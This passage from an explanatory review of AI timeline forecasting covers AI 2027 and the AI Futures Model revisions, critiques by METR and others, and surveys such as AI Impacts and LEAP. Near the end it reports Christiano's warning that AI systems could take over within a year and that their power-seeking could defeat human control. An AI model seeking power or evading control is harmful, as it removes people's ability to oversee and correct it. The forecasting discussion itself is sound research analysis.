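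The experimenters would then have to check whether the improvements still worked in a full-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford, and find out which parts of research the agents had left to people. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026) proposes a standard list of research tasks for tracking this. A speed-up near ten that held at full scale would remove most of Erdil's reason for doubting an early explosion, while one near two would mean that Kokotajlo's fast takeoff could not happen until more chips were available.

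Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on these quantities, including how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Existing rules either do not properly cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report.

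## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast four times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The first revision moved the forecast date for full coding automation several years later, and the next three moved it earlier. The group explains each change, and these explanations help show how much of a timeline depends on events and how much on modelling choices.

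| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

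### Writing the scenario

*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they intended it as a prediction, not a recommendation.

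In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain at first uses AI to do in one week the algorithmic research that would otherwise take a week and a half, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario's whole takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, as happening during 2027.

When work on the scenario began in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027, but by publication it was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander, who wrote the post, and others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in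 five possible futures would be slower.

In a LessWrong discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one commenter complained that the AI 2027 scenario was faster than even its authors' mode, which made it awkward to grade. One author replied that it was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. Another reader pointed out that a story made of the most likely next steps will usually be too fast overall.

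To check that last point, suppose a scenario has ten steps in a row, and each most likely takes one month but averages two, because any of them could take much longer. A writer who picks the most likely duration for every step gets a total of ten months. But if the steps are independent and their durations follow a right-skewed gamma distribution (shape 2), the most likely total is 19 months. The author replied that "mode" had meant only the most likely calendar year. That clarifies the title, but the reader's point still applies to the events in the story, because the authors wrote it one period at a time.

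### The timeline supplement

A supplement to AI 2027 used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One method extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. The forecasters then shortened the resulting timeline to allow for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

The other method started from the date when AI would do as well as possible on RE-Bench, METR's set of short research-engineering tasks. The forecasters then listed the gaps between such tasks and a real engineer's job, such as longer projects, larger bodies of code and goals that no automatic test can check. They estimated how long each gap would take to close and added the total to the starting date. For example, if AI mastered the benchmark in mid-2026 and five gaps took four months each, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028. If AI made research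 1.5 times as fast in the meantime, the 20 months would shrink to about 13.

It made sense to count the gaps between benchmark performance and real-world ability. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored worse than OpenAI's o3 on a well-known programming benchmark, yet almost everyone the reviewer spoke to preferred Sonnet for real programming. But nobody had measured how long any of the gaps would take to close, so the method still relied on guesses, though it used several smaller ones instead of a single large one.

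The blogger titotal published the best-known criticism of the supplement in June 2025. It focused on the superexponential curve, an option in the time-horizon method that makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows such a curve with a first doubling of four months.

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
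|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | 120 months | 38 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI whose time horizon today was ten doublings shorter, or about a thousand times shorter, would reach the goal only nine months later. The curve therefore gives an early date almost regardless of how capable current systems are. titotal also argued that METR's data gave little support for this curve, and that other curves fitted the past about as well but gave very different dates.

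The forecasters accepted some of titotal's technical corrections but defended the superexponential option. They argued, as the AI Futures Project did again in December 2025, that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both. With every other input at its median, the time-horizon method gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one.

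### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the supplement with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from current systems to superintelligence in three stages.

The first stage is the automation of coding. In the original version, the forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder (AC) would need, and the model calculates the effective compute required to reach it. This differs from extending the trend on METR's graph, because the supply of chips and researchers may grow more slowly, while AI's own contribution to research should grow. The forecaster can also choose whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

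In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill that separates a SAR from an AC. Lifland's latest estimate is that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one, so better taste could help a lot even without more chips. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how fast that taste improves as effective compute grows, and how far automated coding can speed up research before chips run short.

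The third stage begins with a SAR and is the feedback loop discussed in the previous section, driven mainly by research taste. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, so acceleration has to come from additional chips and other sources. These doublings get shorter instead in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. Some simulations go from a SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion stalls until more chips arrive.

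With Lifland's median inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. This is a little over three years later than the old model's forecast assuming exponential growth, and five years later than its forecast assuming superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | 2 years later |
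| New estimates of various parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the chips needed for experiments | 1 year later |

The two-year item came from two mistakes and one change of mind. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This ignored diminishing returns, and its developers say they had not realised they were making this assumption.

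The old model also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before reaching the superhuman coder level. It assumed that an AI halfway to that level, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder would make research 16 times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it four times as fast. The new model estimates a smaller speed-up for such an AI. A bug in the old code explains about half of the difference, and an optimistic choice of formula explains the rest.

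Only about seven months of the five years came from AI's 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The rest came from changes to the model and its estimates. Lifland had already suspected that the model contained mistakes he had not found, so in April 2025 he moved his own median for a superhuman coder to 2030, later than his model's forecast of December 2028.

### METR's criticism

Kwa developed a simpler model out of dissatisfaction with this one, which has 33 parameters. In METR's research note, Kwa warns that such a complex model is hard to understand and can be very sensitive to its assumptions. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

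This is the same weakness titotal found in the older model. Kwa doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to determine the parameter. Kokotajlo had reported a smaller effect when he published the model. Switching from a superexponential to an exponential trend delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034, although an exponential trend with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

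Kwa also questions how the AI Futures Model treats the last stage of coding automation. The model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, and the curve levels off at 105%. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling lets the curve reach full automation at a finite level of capability. A curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would only approach it. The choice is reasonable in principle, since AI will presumably be able to do every coding task eventually, but Kwa calls the figure of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

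However, after building the simpler model, Kwa concluded that the complex model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The two models share many assumptions, so this shows only that most of the 33 parameters have little effect on the forecast date, and the problem with the one parameter that has a large effect remains.

### The April 2026 revision

Three months later, the group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier. It had added newly tested AI systems and switched to METR's updated tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon currently takes to double from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the trend is exponential, Kokotajlo's change alone moves the forecast 15 months earlier for every ten doublings still needed.

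After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three working years to one. This removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast. Unlike the first change, which was a response to measurements, this one came from his being impressed by the model, and another forecaster could have been just as impressed without changing the requirement.

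The forecasters also considered evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers they respect at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters gave these researchers' views a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies believed an AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

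Kokotajlo had signalled the direction of the revision in December, when he wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to move that way. A forecaster who expects, on average, to move a date six months earlier should do so at once, since that expectation is already based on what the forecaster knows. Kokotajlo may have had good reasons to wait until he could explain the change, but waiting meant that the late-2029 date was already somewhat later than his evidence suggested.

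### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the forecasters were looking for a better measure to extrapolate than time horizons. They favoured coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of one means AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the uplift minus one, the extra speed AI provides, and assume it grows exponentially.

The method needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (uplift minus 1). The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

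All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average of 4. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and his figure for coding alone would presumably have been higher.

The survey also gave a growth rate. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend than a typical model, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, this inflates the level of uplift more than its growth rate. Kokotajlo still chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who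 thought growth was slower.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of METR's range | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |

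These dates span less than two years, while METR's two dates for AC are 21 years apart. This narrower range is the main advantage of using uplift. Nobody knows whether an AC needs a time horizon of a month or a decade, but engineers can at least reason about how much faster coding would have to be before a company no longer needed them. The main disadvantage is that uplift is much harder to measure than test performance.

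The other new method extrapolates revenue. The group tried a crude version in December, when the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The August version relates the leading developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, each 15-point rise in the index had accompanied a tenfold increase in revenue. The forecaster then guesses what a company's revenue will be when it first has an AC.

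Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year in revenue and would earn $1 trillion with an AC. Its revenue has to grow 20-fold, which takes about 20 months at sixfold growth a year, the middle of the authors' expected range. Revenue can be measured more accurately than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. A company might also use its first AC for its own research and earn nothing from it for months.

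Kokotajlo found it striking that his estimates for uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to similar AC dates, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because one person chose the inputs for all three and the methods share the same model of how chips, staff and software will grow. The authors say they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs for it.

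Each forecaster gave the three methods different weights, with the most on uplift, and then adjusted the result. Kokotajlo brought his date forward by a month because events seemed to be unfolding at about three-quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident and cut the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He worried about unknown errors and that AI's reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

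The August version also made takeoff slower. The earlier model had let companies benefit from better algorithms immediately, but in practice they usually have to train a new model first. The August dates were the first that the group explicitly made conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

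They also compared the figure with *AI 2027* by reproducing the scenario's trends in their model. In that run, AI's contribution reached 1.7 times in April 2027, so Anthropic appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. In August the same group had judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The November comparison is narrower, because it uses one quantity at one company rather than the many predictions covered in August.

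All the authors now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland had not expected even an AC until January 2030. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. If a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then TED-AI must follow by the end of the year in at least five out of seven futures where a SAR arrives in 2027. The forecast therefore relies on a very fast takeoff as well as an early SAR.

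The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They used several simple methods and a version of their full model.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
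| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates, one that includes uncertainty about the inputs and one that doesn't. It assumes progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, so the early date comes entirely from that pace being faster than the historical one. The index method gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help until 12 months ago and all the speed-up has come since.

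The straight-line and exponential methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Dates based on self-reported uplift could be too early if staff overestimate it. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which Erdil and others doubt. Most of the other methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of it. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates in the table move later.

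The filtered model starts with many simulations run with the existing parameter ranges and keeps only those in which AI's contribution was about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is why a SAR followed so soon. Few simulations remained, and in those that did, several parameters happened to have extreme values.

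Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later. Simulations that reach 1.7 in November are typically below 1.2 in May, so the extra condition removes many of those that rise fastest.

Filtering treats 1.7 as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI's contribution is as large as 1.7, and thinks a result like METR's is ten times as likely if it is. The chance then rises to 29%. To reach 68%, the result would have to be 50 times as likely. The authors could answer that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong, so it should count for little. That is reasonable, but it also weakens the filtered model, which uses the same parameter ranges.

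The forecasters looked for the error in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One of the sources they most suspect is how the model treats coding AI just short of an AC. They had already revised this part in December 2025, reducing how much such AI helps research, and that change accounted for two of the five years by which the date moved. The mistakes they found were real, but if METR's estimate is right, the corrected model went too far in the other direction.

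Another prediction Kokotajlo made in December may help explain the miss. He thought progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an AI practises tasks and receives a score. He expected this expansion to slow once reinforcement learning used up most of the available training computation, and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR instead found an acceleration at Anthropic that had begun two months before he wrote.

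### Objections to the 1.7 estimate

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later argued that AI's contribution was probably much smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which doubling the usual growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If Anthropic doubled that growth, AI and all other causes would account for only the remaining factor of about 1.5.

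Anthropic probably did increase experiments faster than usual, since more productive researchers can make better use of chips. AI would then still be an indirect cause of the extra progress. But the distinction matters for the forecast, because a company cannot keep increasing its share of the world's chips indefinitely.

Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. He had earlier calculated that a sevenfold uplift would explain most of the acceleration, but he now thinks even that has absurd consequences. His figures are consistent with seven times the speed being worth as much as 49 times the staff. In that case, a company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI, and he suspects Anthropic's researchers would not agree to that exchange.

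OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. By the same rule, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 10% to 12%. GPT-5.2 is a suitable comparison because METR's acceleration also began in late 2025. OpenAI's researchers might get less from AI than Anthropic's do, but probably not this much less. Their answers are as subjective as the staff polls at Anthropic, but it is harder to exaggerate casually when asked how many colleagues you would give up.

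Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models had caught up with its rivals' models in public tests. If AI research now depended mainly on having the best internal AI, a company that had fallen behind should have struggled to catch up. Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased systems. Gemini's progress is weaker evidence than the OpenAI survey, since a company with enough chips and good researchers could catch up even while AI was speeding up everyone's work.

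### Other forecasters' responses

Mowshowitz thought that the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He gave two reasons for caution: past observations are noisy, and small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone is reached.

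He also asked why so many people needed METR's report to change their minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He thought forecasters should already have taken most of this into account. That criticism has some merit for a group whose dates have moved earlier three times in a row. But the companies have an interest in sounding impressive, so it was reasonable for forecasters to change their forecasts further once an outside evaluator had examined the data.

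Dwarkesh Patel's date of 2030 was also new in November. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. One of the main reasons for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic. But answers in mathematics are among the easiest to check, so this progress is weaker evidence of the research taste that a SAR needs.

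Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, gave the most alarming response. In an interview with Patel, summarised by Mowshowitz, Christiano said that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until developers were much better at controlling and securing AI. His timeline is for a loss of human control, which depends on whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, as well as on how quickly AI improves. A forecaster could therefore agree with him about the pace of progress and still think a takeover in 2027 unlikely.

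## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

The AI Futures Project's forecasters know the subject unusually well, but there are only a few of them and they share a model. Other organisations combine the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people into a single date, which depends on whom they ask, how they combine the answers and, above all, how they word the question.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

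In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research. According to its *FAQ*, for the 2023 survey staff looked for the contact details of everyone who had published at any of five large AI conferences or in one journal, and wrote individually to about 20,000 people. About 15% took part, which gave 2,778 respondents. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts paid respondents for their time.

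Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. For questions about dates, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the probability that a milestone would arrive within a given number of years, and the other half for the year by which it would have a given chance of having arrived. Asking for a year tends to produce earlier dates.

Each respondent gives only a few points, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The survey's median date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the average curve crosses 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

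An average curve can differ a lot from the typical respondent's curve. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2048 at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The average is 35%, but the median is 20%. The real answers were about as spread out. In a reanalysis that combined two versions of the question about full automation, the middle half of answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends a different summary of the same survey, that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Both this and an even chance by 2047 are accurate summaries, but they would give readers very different impressions. The newer one seems better because its 55-year range shows how little the researchers agree. However, part of the difference between the two summaries comes from the second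 version of the question.

### Every task and every occupation

That second version covered "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The average curve put the probability of reaching this milestone at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median forecasts for the two milestones are 69 years apart. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one version of the question, so differences between the people who answered can't explain the gap, and no respondent contradicted themselves.

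80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a world in which machines are better at everything but people still work in some jobs, such as the priesthood. The order of the questions is another likely cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answered questions about several specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought hard about the job most difficult to automate will probably give a later date for the whole economy than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

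The answers about AI researchers also seem inconsistent with the rest. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet the average curve gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task, including research, by 2027. Some of the discrepancy comes from comparing a median with an average. The rest suggests that many respondents had not considered how the milestones relate to one another, which is a problem for using the survey to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

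More respondents would not help. With more than two thousand answers, the random error in the median is already small compared with 69 years.

Comparisons over time are more useful, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the 2022 figure as 2059 in its preliminary results. Either way, the date barely moved in six years and then came forward 13 years in one, just after ChatGPT appeared. The date for full automation of labor also came forward, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts had meanwhile expanded the survey from two conferences to six venues, so the mix of respondents was somewhat different. The change in the sample seems unlikely to explain all of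 a shift this large, though, and the dates for both wordings moved in the same direction.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* also summarises the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of its time, although the 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. The delay of nearly two years is a bigger drawback, because the respondents' dates reflect opinion in late 2024, before METR had published its time-horizon trend and before coding agents were in wide use.

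### Who answers

The 2023 survey's results could be misleading if the 85% of invited researchers who didn't reply think differently from those who did. A reader of Grace's (2024) summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI had less reason to open the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a related concern that expert surveys in general may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve and who would therefore tend to give early dates.

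AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to the first objection. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction, or something equally bad, as everyone else. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw what it was about. The 15% response rate is not low for an invitation list of 20,000, and a similar survey by other researchers got 4%.

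Most of these checks concern opinions about risk, so the dates could still be biased. The best evidence suggests that a fully representative survey would have given a slightly earlier date, contrary to the usual suspicion. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner.

A harder problem to fix is that the respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting its progress. Someone can publish excellent papers on one type of algorithm without following how quickly the whole field is moving.

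### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results is more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change in who answered. The panel began in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer too. The institute plans monthly waves of questions until 2028. In the first three waves, panellists also wrote 1.7 million words explaining their reasoning.

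LEAP's panellists disagree mostly within professions, and LEAP found hardly any sign that economists doubt AI while people in the industry believe in it, as is popularly thought. When the institute compared the professions on each question, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would have done so by chance. The policy experts, the largest group, include staff of Epoch AI and RAND, so the panel is not wholly independent of the organisations whose forecasts it might be used to check.

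LEAP first published forecasts of AGI in its eighth wave, which panellists answered in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition is roughly as demanding as the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, and much more demanding than its Automated Coder.

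The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it by 2050. People who quote "AGI by 2050" usually drop that condition. Multiplying a probability that assumes AGI before 2100 by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
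| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

By this calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The first wave of the panel had no equivalent question, so it is not known how far these dates have moved since then. The institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like the credit card, and level 8 a "technology of the century", like electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

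| Group | Average expected level, mid-2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The table covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, even though AI improved quickly in the nine months between the two. Another 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so the change in the average is a net figure, with nearly as many people losing confidence in AI as gaining it.

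In the same wave, the median expert's short-term and longer-term forecasts implied very different growth rates. METR's highest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. But the median expert also thought AI would need until 2030 to reach eight hours, which is only 1.2 more doublings in four years, or one every 39 months. The panel as a whole therefore seems to have expected normal progress until the end of 2026 and then a sharp slowdown. Some panellists may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. A simpler explanation is that people answer each question separately, and picture "a few years away" without working out the growth rate it requires. If they do that for a measured quantity, they probably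 do it for AGI as well.

### Questions that the panel itself will settle

No objective test shows whether AGI exists, so LEAP asks panellists to predict what the panel will later conclude. The eighth wave counts AGI as existing once more than half the panellists agree that it does. This method, which researchers call intersubjective resolution, lets the institute score forecasts and reward accuracy on questions that no measurement could settle.

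The institute also used this device in the first wave, but misreported the results. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's report presented these predicted shares of panellists as the probabilities of the scenarios.

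A reader noticed that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panellist might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses that scenario, and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both should answer 30%, but the first thinks that rapid progress, as most people would judge it, will not happen, while the second gives it a 30% chance.

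The institute agreed straight away that it should have mentioned that the scenarios were only the closest matches, but it defended the probabilities for longer. The blogger titotal, who had also criticised the *AI 2027* supplement, helped to convince the institute that they were an error, and it had corrected the report by early December 2025. The new version states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, which the answers do support.

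The same reader thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. A panellist who expected less than that had no suitable option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the nearest scenario, and that some of them thought the slow one had already come true. If well-informed people disagree that much about the present, some of the disagreement in forecasts must come from reading the same words differently.

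The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the voting problem because panellists gave a probability that a majority would agree, which either happens or doesn't. But the panel is due to end in 2028 and the median date is 2050, so nobody will be able to settle most of these forecasts in the way the question describes unless the institute keeps a panel going for decades. The forecasts are also for when the panel agrees, which could be some time after the system appears if people argue about whether it qualifies.

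### Experts and superforecasters

The institute had compared experts and superforecasters before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade one another. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI, and the AI experts expected AGI considerably sooner than the superforecasters.

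According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. Hadshar's median of about 2090 for transformative AI was also based on superforecasters' predictions from the same tournament. The milestones differ, but in both cases the superforecasters were among the most sceptical people who had studied the subject.

By 2026 superforecasters were no longer more sceptical of early dates than experts. Those on LEAP gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, after allowing for the condition, which was slightly higher than the experts' figure. They also expected an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The rise from 25% to 40% overstates how much superforecasters have changed their minds, because the definitions of AGI differ and LEAP's excludes robotics. Still, sceptics of early dates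 can no longer point out, as they could in 2022, that the people with the best forecasting records are sceptics too.

LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, still followed the older pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that experts usually expected more progress when the two groups differed. Neither group has overestimated near-term progress so far, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most.

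### Metaculus and Samotsvety

The main AGI question on Metaculus is about the date when somebody publicly announces a single system that meets four conditions:

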